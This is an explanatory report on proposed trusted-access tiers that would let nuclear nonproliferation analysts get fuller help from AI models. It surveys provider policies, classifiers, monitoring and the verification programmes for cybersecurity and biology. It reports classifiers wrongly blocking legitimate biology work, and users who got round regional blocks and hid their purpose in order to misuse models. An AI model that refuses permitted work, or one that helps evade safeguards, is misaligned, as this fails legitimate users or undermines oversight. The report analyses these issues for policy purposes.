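# Trusted-access tiers for nuclear nonproliferation researchers and who is entitled to them

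## Nonproliferation analysts and the nuclear limits on AI models

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states and groups that do not have them. A nonproliferation analyst is anyone, inside or outside government, whose work is to detect, assess or prevent that spread. Much of the work is technical. To find out whether a foreign plant makes reactor fuel or bomb material, an analyst has to ask many of the same questions as the plant's own engineers.

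AI providers limit what their models will tell the public about nuclear weapons and the materials for them. In cybersecurity and the life sciences, some providers also run trusted-access tiers, which give verified users help that the model withholds from everyone else. Nobody has settled whether nonproliferation analysts should have their own tier, who would run it, or who would qualify. Such a tier would give analysts help with nuclear questions that public models refuse or cut short, but nobody would get help with weapon design.

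### Who does the work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-related body in Vienna, inspects civil nuclear programmes to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors visit sites, measure nuclear material and check the agency's seals and cameras. Analysts at headquarters compare the inspectors' findings with satellite images, trade information and the state's declarations. This accounting, inspection and analysis is called safeguards. The public sees the results mainly through the Director General's reports to the agency's governing board, such as the long series *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

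Governments also employ nonproliferation analysts. In the United States, many work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the warhead stockpile and much of the country's nonproliferation work. Its nonproliferation office exists to "deny, detect, and defeat nuclear and radiological threats", according to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026). The US national laboratories do much of the technical research. For example, Francisco Parada and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory published *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* in 2024.

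Many nonproliferation analysts work outside government. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, at the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, is one of the larger university centres. Three of its scholars, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), argued in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI companies, governments and weapons experts should agree on restraint before AI changes the routes to a bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, closely follows the IAEA's reporting on Iran. In its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, David Albright and colleagues use the agency's inventory figures to estimate how fast Iran could make material for a weapon.

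Non-governmental organisations overlap with both. In 2010, Austria's foreign ministry and the James Martin Center set up the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), which trains diplomats and publishes research. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), written there, discusses the risks that the most advanced AI models pose to nuclear security. Sarah Case Lackner was previously a senior nuclear security officer at the IAEA, and careers like hers are one reason an employer's name is a poor guide to what an analyst knows.

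Independent analysts work from commercial satellite images, customs records and company registers, alone or in loose partnership with an institute. In 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that Decker Eveleth, working with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center, had spotted more than a hundred apparent missile silos under construction in the desert of western China. The methods are changing quickly. Shaw and colleagues cite a forthcoming article by Yanliang Pan on using machine learning to track nuclear and missile programmes from open sources.

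### What an analyst has to know

Fissile material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Neither is available ready-made in nature, so a state has to enrich uranium, or run a reactor and chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel. Both routes need industrial plant, which is why safeguards follow the material more than the scientists. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' joint safety body, concludes that a malicious actor's main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material and that hazardous knowledge matters less. This conclusion came from workshops on theft and sabotage, which left out weapons development because the subject needs classified information. It fits terrorist groups well but governments less well, because a government can try to make the material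 itself, and then knowing how to make it matters more.

Natural uranium contains a small share of a lighter form of the element that sustains a chain reaction far more readily than the rest. Enrichment raises that share, today usually in fast-spinning centrifuges. Most power reactors run on lightly enriched uranium, while a bomb needs a much higher share of the lighter form. The same kind of machine can produce both, so the existence of an enrichment plant does little to show whether it is meant for fuel or weapons. Analysts look at the plant's size, its output and how highly it has enriched uranium, and ask whether these make sense for the reactors the state actually has.

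Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. It excludes building the weapon and fitting it to a missile, so a short breakout time does not mean that a usable weapon is equally close. Analysts estimate it from the size and enrichment level of the state's existing stock and the number and performance of its centrifuges. Outsiders know some of these only from the IAEA's reports and have to assume the rest, so two competent analysts can reach different estimates.

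Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The treaty does not forbid enrichment, so a state can build much of what a weapons programme needs while staying within the rules. Inspectors have to infer from physical evidence whether the programme's purpose is civil or military. The treaty is under strain. Its 2026 review conference ended without an agreed final document, and negotiators had struck every mention of AI from the draft, as Shaw and colleagues report.

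Detecting a weapons programme takes some of the knowledge used to run one. An inspector must know how a declared plant normally operates to notice when it is operating oddly. Someone reading purchase records must recognise which ordinary-looking goods a secret plant would need and which substitutes its managers might accept. The overlap depends on the task. Comparing two satellite images of a building site takes a trained eye and modest technical knowledge, while estimating breakout time requires working through an enrichment plant's performance in some detail.

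AI could help with a fair amount of this. Shaw and colleagues mention spotting changes at sensitive sites in satellite images, combining noisy signs such as procurement patterns, and building digital replicas of facilities so that IAEA inspectors arrive with better questions. The National Academies' 2026 webinar announcement, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, adds analyzing proliferation risks and planning safeguards for new reactor types. These sources mostly describe what AI may do and do not show how much of this help analysts already get from public models.

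The same help is also useful to malicious actors. Open-source analysts gather scattered public information and infer from it what goes on inside a facility. The Frontier Model Forum lists almost the same skill among its capabilities of concern, because an attacker could use it to find a facility's weak points. Trade work has the same problem. In *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, Lackner and Zarka (2025) warn that AI models could help a malicious actor produce counterfeit certificates, and they also recommend AI to the people whose job is to catch the counterfeits. A model may have no way to tell who is asking from the text of a single request.

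### What providers forbid

Three large providers publish their prohibitions in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which describe what its chatbot should avoid producing, also include a line on weapons. OpenAI uses "CBRNE" to mean chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

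| Provider | Nearest rule to nuclear work | Written room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No developing or acquiring nuclear weapons, including "weapons-critical technology (such as fissile material production, enrichment, or device design)" | Verification programmes in selected fields; tailored contracts for certain government customers |
| OpenAI | No "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE"; no national-security or intelligence use without approval | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners |
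| Google | No content that facilitates terrorism, violence or illegal activities; Gemini should not give "guides for building weapons" | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or public benefit that outweighs the harm |

Only Anthropic's wording covers the technical subjects that analysts study. Anthropic forbids *developing* the technology, and a researcher who estimates another country's enrichment output is not developing anything. On a plain reading, most nonproliferation work breaks no rule, but Anthropic does not say so. Its rules on hacking explicitly protect authorised security research, but it has no similar provision for nuclear analysis.

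OpenAI's ban on weapons work is more general and gives an analyst less to worry about, but its clause on national security is a greater concern. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required its own review and approval for any use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes". The clause plainly covers a government analyst. It may or may not cover a university researcher who studies a foreign enrichment programme on a foundation grant, because the published text does not define the boundary. OpenAI's rule may therefore depend on whom the work is for, while Anthropic's depends on what the user is building.

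Google's policy dates from December 2024 and does not mention nuclear weapons, or weapons of any kind. Its ban on helping people obtain regulated substances arguably covers fissile material. Its exceptions are the widest of the three, since scientific purpose alone can count, though Google offers no procedure for researchers to claim one in advance. This does not mean that Google's models are the most forthcoming on nuclear questions. The length of a written policy does not determine how openly a model answers, because the wording is only one of the limits on its answers.

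### Four kinds of restriction

Analysts face four kinds of restriction on AI models: written rules, trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact monitoring. Providers often call these measures "safeguards", which can cause confusion in a field where the IAEA has used that word for decades.

A written rule is a term of the contract between the provider and the user, and doesn't block anything by itself. An analyst may first learn of it when a university's lawyers ask whether a project is allowed, and a cautious employer can stop the work before anyone has asked the model a question. Written rules also give the provider grounds for closing an account.

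A trained refusal comes from the model itself, which the developer has taught to decline certain requests. The analyst sees an apology, or an answer that goes vague at the point of interest. The vague answer is in some ways worse because it is harder to notice. Trained refusals depend on wording and context, so an honest explanation of the purpose may help, but deliberately trying to trick the model into answering, known as jailbreaking, carries a risk for the user. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that the company removes users who persist in trying.

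A classifier is a separate AI system that labels a conversation as harmless or concerning and can trigger a block or a review. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives a fairly full account of how classifiers are used with the Claude Fable 5 model. Small classifiers check both the requests to the model and its answers. When one flags a problem, a less capable model answers the request instead.

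To reduce the risk of missing dangerous requests, Anthropic gave its classifier a safety margin, so it also blocks requests that are very probably innocent. At launch, it blocked almost all biology questions. A revision in August 2026 cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests, so many of the requests blocked at launch had been legitimate ones wrongly labelled as concerning. The revised classifier still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology, and Anthropic regards those blocks as intended. Better tuning therefore helps ordinary users, but specialists whose questions really are dual-use will stay blocked until the provider has a way of knowing who they are.

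It is unclear how far this applies to nuclear questions. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the trade news site VKTR listed cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of models as the subjects that could set off the switch. It did not list nuclear questions, although Anthropic has had a nuclear classifier, developed with the NNSA, since 2025. For an earlier model, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* described filters aimed at long, end-to-end workflows for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and not meant to block general scientific discussion. Based on that description, filters should usually allow an analyst's single question, but seem more likely to block an analyst who builds up a detailed picture of an enrichment programme over a long session.

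Monitoring happens after the model has answered. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a mix of automated systems and human review, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists loss of access among the penalties. By looking at patterns across many conversations, a provider can catch people who hide their purpose in any single one. In September 2026, McPhillips's CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported that Anthropic had closed multiple accounts, and that some of the users had got round regional blocks and disguised the aim of their research. A legitimate analyst risks losing an account after months of normal use. However, Anthropic states that running into a block is not in itself a sign of a violation, and OpenAI lets users appeal.

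Monitoring has a second drawback, which affects inspectors most. The provider can review only the conversations it keeps, and the IAEA treats much of what its inspectors learn as confidential. An IAEA analyst could therefore be entitled to ask a question but unable to send it to a company's servers.

A trusted-access tier would not remove all four restrictions at once. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), approved users get fewer classifier blocks, but the usage policy still applies to them in full, and Anthropic retains their data by default to monitor for misuse. A nuclear tier designed the same way would mostly mean a looser classifier. It would do little about refusals that come from training unless the provider also offered a differently trained model.

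### Whether a nuclear tier exists

As of 6 December 2026, no provider is known to have opened a trusted-access tier for nuclear work. Anthropic's policy introduces its two named verification programmes, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, with "such as", which leaves room for others, but the company has not announced any. When it released its newest top models in November, only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

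In the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, providers work with outside experts on threat models, tests and ways to reduce risk, but the workstream does not give anyone access. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reports that a bipartisan bill of July 2026 in Congress would have the NNSA set up a programme to evaluate AI on nuclear matters, which also concerns testing rather than access. The Frontier Model Forum says there is substantial uncertainty about which further protective measures are needed and which industry should put them in place. This may help explain why no provider has designed exceptions.

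Analysts might also get access through private arrangements, which outsiders would not necessarily hear about. OpenAI can grant a partner an exception under written terms, and Anthropic can write special contracts for some government customers. In a 2025 report on its protections against misuse, Anthropic said it exempts some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organisation is legitimate, that they comply with its policies and that their information security is sound. On its help page for the Sonnet 4.5 filters, Anthropic tells researchers with a legitimate need to contact support. A nonproliferation analyst could try this today, but would have no published criteria for nuclear work and would not know whether anyone in the field has succeeded.

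## How AI companies verify users for restricted capabilities

The nearest precedents for a nuclear tier are the programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, of which Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is the best documented. Its users have much the same problem as nonproliferation analysts. A tester hired to check a company's defences has to attack its computers, and so asks an AI model many of the same questions as a criminal.

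### Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers

According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), in April the company gave its strongest model to a few organisations that secure the world's most critical software, through Project Glasswing. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Other security teams could join a separate, single-tier verification programme that reduced the blocks on less capable models. In October 2026, Anthropic split that programme into three tiers and added its strongest models, the Mythos line, to all of them.

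Defense Access is for people who protect systems. It covers work such as responding to break-ins, taking malicious software apart and checking whether a reported weakness is real. Both organisations and individuals can apply. Among individuals, Anthropic names independent researchers, open-source maintainers, and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards. By default, Anthropic does not limit how many people in an approved organisation may use the tier.

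Red Team Access also lets users write attack tools and code, and do penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. Only organisations can apply, mainly testing firms and in-house teams whose core work is of this kind. Each may have up to 75 users.

Specialized Access is for authorised attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids or the networks banks use to transfer money, and for research into the most severe techniques. An organisation may have up to 25 users. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an applicant, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access.

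Some uses are forbidden in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Model restrictions in other fields also remain, so a user approved for penetration testing would not get fuller nuclear assistance. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused or wrongly flagged on work their tier allows.

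Anthropic divides its access tiers by task, and it advises customers with more than one tier to give each tier only to the staff who need it. A provider could divide nuclear work similarly, with light checks for comparing satellite images and stricter ones for detailed work on an enrichment plant's performance.

### From application to decision

An applicant signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and verifies as an individual or as a business, a category that includes nonprofits, universities and government teams. An organisation submits one application through an administrator of its account, and approval does not carry over to its other accounts. A small nonproliferation group inside a large university might therefore have to persuade a central office to apply or open its own account.

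Applicants then verify their identity with a physical photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Those applying on behalf of an organisation also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Depending on the verification method, Anthropic can store a scan of the document, a photo or video of the user and a record of "facial geometry", according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

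Anthropic lists no nationality requirement for any of the three tiers, but in June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release. Techzine reported that Anthropic withdrew both models for all users because it had no immediate way to verify who they were, and suggested that the identity checks might be a way to bring the models back. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

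After the identity check, the applicant describes the work and how Claude would help with it, confirms that certain security controls are in place, and accepts the terms. For Defense Access, the lowest tier, Anthropic requires nothing else, such as a certificate, publication or reference, and aims to decide within two days. This tier therefore depends mostly on knowing who the user is and being able to monitor what they do afterwards.

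Red Team Access requires professional evidence, which varies by applicant. An in-house team must prove that its organisation runs a real security programme, using the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a certificate or audit report under a recognised security standard, or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, give its rough size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It can show competence through members' offensive-security certificates, public work such as conference talks, or a redacted internal test report, and must provide at least one of these. Government teams provide the same evidence, except proof of a security programme.

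A testing firm that outside bodies already recognize needs only one piece of evidence, such as a professional accreditation, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two or more certified testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

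Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without relying on the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. The name on the evidence also has to match the person or organisation under review, which would affect open-source analysts who publish under a pseudonym.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, although heavy demand has slowed reviews. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth "in collaboration with the US government". Applicants for that tier must show that they are authorized to test the systems in question and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic does not name the agency involved or say whether the government can veto an applicant. Anyone who applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one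 gets the lower one in the meantime, and rejected applicants may reapply after seven days. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access.

Approval covers only security work on an organisation's own systems and independent research under a bug bounty scheme's rules. A company that wants to serve customers needs a second approval for each service, which takes about a week. Anthropic accepts services in which the company's staff use the model and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers ask the model their own questions.

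These limits follow from Anthropic's view, set out in August, that a malicious user can do the most harm with direct access to a model they can try to steer, and much less if they receive only a particular output, such as a patch for a vulnerability. The company therefore put Mythos 5 inside security products before it opened the model itself to more people.

### Programmes for the life sciences

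Anthropic runs a second programme for biologists. When it loosened Fable 5's biology restrictions in August 2026, it promised trusted access for the professional biologists whom the model still blocked. Life-science researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic describes those it admits as "vetted organizations" and by default keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The usage policy mentions "program-specific eligibility criteria" but doesn't list them, because Anthropic leaves them to each programme. The life-sciences programme is therefore a less useful template than the cybersecurity one.

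OpenAI has several routes for biologists to get access to restricted capabilities. The earliest was a private arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Institutions must request an application from their account representative, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks output associated with weaponisation. A nuclear tier would need a similar division between dual-use answers and weaponisation output.

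OpenAI now also has a public application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for organisations seeking access to its mainline models. The person applying must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to the organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The organisation must have a biology research purpose consistent with its institutional mission and be willing to supply further documents before and after approval. OpenAI also asks about protections against insiders and reserves the right to suspend access.

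The contract restricts each customer to the activities in its approved application. The permitted fields include vaccine development and laboratory support, but also biosecurity, regulatory compliance and "life-sciences diligence", so an applicant does not need to run experiments to have an acceptable purpose. A nonproliferation institute would want a similar clause because it studies dangerous technology but does not build it.

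OpenAI requires customers to cover its costs if a third party brings a claim because someone used the access in breach of the terms. This could cause trouble for a small institute. OpenAI exempts government entities that are legally barred from making such a promise, but it doesn't exempt think tanks. The IAEA is an intergovernmental body with its own legal immunities, and would probably have to negotiate separate terms.

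OpenAI keeps its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, apart from these programmes. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two new routes to the model that OpenAI opened in May 2026. Rosalind Biodefense sponsors teams that build defences against disease outbreaks and biological attacks, and is open to qualified applicants worldwide. One of the first participants was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. The other route is for "select U.S. government and allied partners" with an approved public-health or biodefence mission, so a government's relations with Washington can affect whether its scientists qualify.

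OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications from universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated bodies, small and medium-sized companies and other qualified research teams. Applicants explain who is involved, what they will do, when and where, and how they will share the results. They also submit a budget and answer questions on biosecurity and access controls. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and gives no detailed feedback on rejections, though applicants may revise and resubmit.

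OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results. Open-source nonproliferation analysts could easily offer one, because they publish most of what they find. An IAEA analyst working with confidential inspection data could not commit to sharing results in the same way.

The government route already includes organisations with nuclear links. OpenAI is working with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on medical countermeasures and says it has consulted Los Alamos National Laboratory on biosecurity. Both laboratories design US nuclear weapons. OpenAI has also given GPT-Rosalind to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, so it can evidently reach terms with an organisation that belongs to no single government. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* lists trusted access for defenders first among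 the five parts of the company's biodefence plan.

Google's prohibited-use policy has no application procedure to compare with these.

| Programme | Who may apply | Evidence | Reviewer | What it unlocks | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check, description of work | Anthropic | Defensive security work | Attack work; uses banned in every tier |
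| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | The same, plus certificates, accreditation, public work or test reports | Anthropic | Authorised penetration testing and attack tools | Tests of critical infrastructure; uses banned in every tier |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems, and a need that Red Team Access does not meet | Anthropic with the US government | Attack tests on critical systems, most severe techniques | Uses banned in every tier |
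| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers in vetted organisations | Criteria specific to the programme | Anthropic | Advanced biology capabilities, including Mythos 5.2 | Uses banned by the usage policy |
| OpenAI: special access | Selected institutions with service agreements | Biosafety and security controls, intended use | OpenAI | More detailed dual-use answers | Weaponisation and other acute risks |
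| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, fit with mission | OpenAI | Mainline models for approved biology work | Anything outside the approved application |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Research teams and organisations worldwide | Project proposal, budget, biosecurity and access controls | OpenAI | Free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects | Not itemised |
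| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind for governments | Selected US government and allied partners | Approved public-health or biodefence mission | OpenAI | GPT-Rosalind for that mission | Not itemised |

Only Defense Access explicitly admits individuals. An independent analyst who asked for a nuclear tier could cite only that precedent, which comes from the field where the provider requires the least evidence.

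### What nuclear applicants could show instead

Some of this procedure would transfer easily to nonproliferation researchers. A provider can check a passport or registration number the same way whatever the applicant studies. OpenAI's requirement that the work fit the institution's mission also suits a nonproliferation centre, whose mission is usually clear from its website and past work. Substitutes for the professional evidence are harder to find.

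Nonproliferation analysis has no widely accepted equivalent of the certificates that penetration testers can earn by passing a practical examination, which employers and providers recognise. The World Institute for Nuclear Security certifies nuclear security professionals, but it concentrates on protecting sites and materials from theft and sabotage. A degree is a poor substitute for a certificate, because people come to the field from law, regional studies and the military as well as from physics and engineering. A provider that required a technical degree would turn away many of them.

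Vulnerability records also have no easy equivalent in nuclear analysis. A CVE credit is useful to a reviewer because the flaw is real, other people can usually reproduce it, and the entry names whoever found it. For an analyst, the equivalent would be a public record of findings that later proved correct, and such records exist. In December 2002, for example, the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of Iran's enrichment site at Natanz, and the head of the IAEA visited the site about two months later. But most claims about a secret programme take years to settle, and inspectors may never get access to check them. Reviewers would have to judge the quality of the reasoning instead, which takes far more expertise than looking up a name in a registry.

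The largest gap concerns consent. In cybersecurity, the owner's permission separates a test from a crime, even when the technique is identical, and Anthropic can ask for confirmation of that permission. Nobody can give an outside analyst comparable permission to study a foreign enrichment plant. The government that owns the plant may be trying to hide it, and independent analysis is valuable partly because it does not depend on that government's agreement.

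The IAEA is a partial exception. Its inspectors work under signed safeguards agreements with states, so the agency could document its authority over a particular case much as a penetration tester can. A national government could also confirm that its own analysts have an official task. A think tank could show a contract with a foreign ministry or a foundation, but this would prove only that the work is funded.

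Biology has a different advantage because research institutions employ people to supervise laboratory work, which is normally needed to turn a model's answer into a dangerous organism. US universities that receive federal money for research on recombinant DNA, for example, must have a biosafety committee to review certain experiments. A provider can treat this oversight as a sign that someone other than the applicant is watching the work.

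A policy institute has no laboratory and usually nothing like a biosafety committee. University ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in research, and do not consider whether a paper on centrifuges would help a weapons programme. The US national laboratories review their staff's work for sensitive information before publication. An institute could set up a smaller version, with a named colleague who approves nuclear projects and checks drafts for details that should not be published. A large centre could do this easily, but a two-person organisation would find it difficult to make the review independent.

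A policy institute could also submit its legal registration, publications, funding sources and the career histories of its senior staff. Several years of published technical work would be fairly strong evidence of a real research purpose, since few people would do that much work just to get an AI account. It would be weaker evidence of independence, because a research institute close to a weapons programme might also have a long publication list and more expert staff than any Washington think tank.

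Existing academic checks would not be enough either. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists unlocks no restricted capabilities, but the company must still decide who counts as a scientist. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, a principal investigator or equivalent verifies once and can then add the researchers in the laboratory. The *Team Plan for Scientists Terms* limit eligibility to accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering and related fields. A nonproliferation centre at a school of international studies could be excluded, even if half its staff are physicists. Letting a senior researcher vouch for a team would still be useful, because junior analysts have not had time to build a record of their own.

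For a satellite-image analyst who works alone, the best evidence is probably a portfolio of published analyses, which lets a reviewer see which sites the analyst studies, how they reason and whether they correct their mistakes. An editor or an established institute could confirm the analyst's identity, just as Anthropic accepts a client reference from a small testing firm. Analysts who publish under a pseudonym would have to reveal their name to the provider. Some would refuse, especially if they study a government that might retaliate against them or their relatives.

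An analyst who compares satellite images may not need much access. Under Anthropic's reasoning about finished outputs, a provider could apply lighter checks to users of a tool that only compares these images and reports what has changed, with no way to ask the underlying model anything else. Such a tool would suit narrow, repetitive tasks, but it would be much less useful to someone estimating breakout time, who has to test one assumption after another and follow up on the answers.

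Someone would also have to judge the evidence. A provider's security staff can recognise a good penetration test because they do similar work, but few of them could tell a sound analysis of an enrichment programme from one that merely seems plausible. Anthropic already brings the US government into its top cybersecurity tier and developed its nuclear classifier with the NNSA, so the NNSA would be an obvious source of reviewers. The IAEA and the larger university centres also have the expertise, but their analysts would be among the likely applicants.

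## Three views on who should get fuller nuclear assistance

Someone has to decide whether analysts should get fuller nuclear assistance, and who can authorize it, before anyone judges an analyst's evidence. AI providers could vet analysts themselves, as they already vet penetration testers and biologists. Governments could keep the decision or hand it to an international body. Or providers could have no tier and apply the same rule to everyone.

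Almost no one has publicly argued for any of these positions on nuclear work specifically. Supporters of provider vetting have to draw on cybersecurity, while supporters of public authority can cite existing US controls on nuclear secrets. The evidence for a single rule comes mostly from experts on theft and sabotage, who were not considering analysts.

### Vetting by providers

Differential access is a strategy of shaping who can use an advanced AI capability so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Its supporters developed it for models that can find and exploit flaws in software. They object that AI developers usually restrict a capability if the harm from misuse looks serious, but seldom work out which defenders could use it safely or what those defenders lose without it.

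That loss matters because restrictions rarely stop attackers permanently. Attackers can use openly released models that lag slightly behind the best ones, or steal a better model, and a government can train its own. Law-abiding defenders can use the open models too, but that leaves them no better equipped than the attackers. Supporters conclude that defenders should get the strongest capabilities first and use the head start to fix weaknesses.

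The riskier a capability is, the fewer defenders get access to it. A developer can open a low-risk capability to everyone and encourage defenders to use it. For a riskier one, it checks who the users are and controls what each can do. It gives only a handful of closely monitored users access to the most dangerous capabilities, but supporters still want some defenders to be among them.

Supporters also want developers to choose a goal before they select users. In nonproliferation, the goal would greatly affect who gets access. A provider that wanted to help the IAEA plan inspections would need to admit only the agency and perhaps the laboratories that support it. If the provider wanted the public to learn of secret plants sooner, it would have to admit think tanks and independent satellite analysts, because they publish what they find.

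The developer then ranks candidates by how many other people depend on their work and how well they can protect the access. The IAEA does well on both criteria because governments around the world rely on its findings and its staff routinely handle confidential data. A small NGO probably has weaker security, but it may still deserve access because one good analysis can reach journalists, diplomats and inspectors. Supporters of differential access favour software suppliers for a similar reason, because one supplier's repair protects all its customers.

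Some candidates will do important work but be unable to keep their access secure. The model's owner can then keep control of the model and give them only the results. Supporters propose this for the most dangerous hacking capabilities, with the owner running simulated attacks for organisations that want to test their defences. Similarly, a provider or a well-secured institute could run an NGO's nuclear questions and check the answers before passing them on, though the NGO would have to reveal what it was investigating.

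A government with an enrichment programme employs engineers who know its machines, and for most questions it doesn't need a commercial AI model. An NGO analyst studying the programme from outside has no such colleagues, so a refusal tends to hinder the analyst more than the programme. This argument is weaker for a government that is just starting out or a group with no engineers, since either might learn more from a model than an analyst would.

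Vetting also helps providers tell legitimate research from harmful use, a task that Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes as "tricky". A provider that knows which users are inspectors can relax its restrictions for them and, if it wishes, tighten them for everyone else. A trusted-access tier could therefore appeal even to people who think public models are already too open about nuclear matters.

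The reasons for leaving the vetting to providers are largely practical. Providers run the models, keep the logs and can quickly change a user's settings or close an account. They already have verification portals and customers in many countries, while a national permit usually carries little weight abroad. A provider can also give selected users a new model before its public release, so IAEA analysts could use that time to learn what a weapons programme might gain from it.

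Some nuclear policy experts have come fairly close to this view. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a February roundtable, lists "verification support" among the lower-risk uses of AI that deserve priority. It offers this as an option for discussion and does not propose that providers vet anyone. But if verification deserves priority, the people who do it have a reasonable claim to better tools.

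The analogy with cybersecurity is weakest after a discovery. A programmer who finds a flaw can usually repair it, and the attack stops working on every system that installs the repair, but an analyst who finds a hidden plant cannot close it. The discovery may lead to an inspection, sanctions or nothing, so the value of a head start depends on how governments respond.

The timescales also differ, since attackers can exploit a software flaw within days of its discovery, whereas building an enrichment plant usually takes years. An analyst without fuller assistance can often reach the same answer more slowly by other means. Provider vetting would help most where warning time is short, for example when a state already holds a large stock of enriched uranium.

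### Decisions by public authorities

The US government has controlled nuclear information by law since 1946. The law's central category is Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (roughly, fissile material) and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category.

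This definition depends on the subject of the data, regardless of who produced it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information alone. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. On this view, a company that decides who may have detailed help with enrichment is taking over a job the law already gives to the state. The state can also investigate an applicant's past, consult its intelligence services and prosecute anyone who breaks the terms.

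The permit regulation, Part 725, is an existing example of public permission. Under it, the Department of Energy issues permits to people and organisations that want Restricted Data on civil nuclear energy for their business, trade or profession. Employers apply for their staff, and self-employed consultants can apply in their own names, which most AI providers' programmes do not allow. Applicants state their citizenship or that of their officers, disclose any foreign control and explain how they would use the data.

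Individuals must be US citizens, and corporations must be organised under US law. The amount of proof rises with the sensitivity of the data:

| Data requested | What the applicant must show | Would an outside nonproliferation analyst with US citizenship qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data in most categories | A potential use in the applicant's work | Probably |
| Secret data in most categories | A need, tied to specific work such as a study or evaluation | Possibly |
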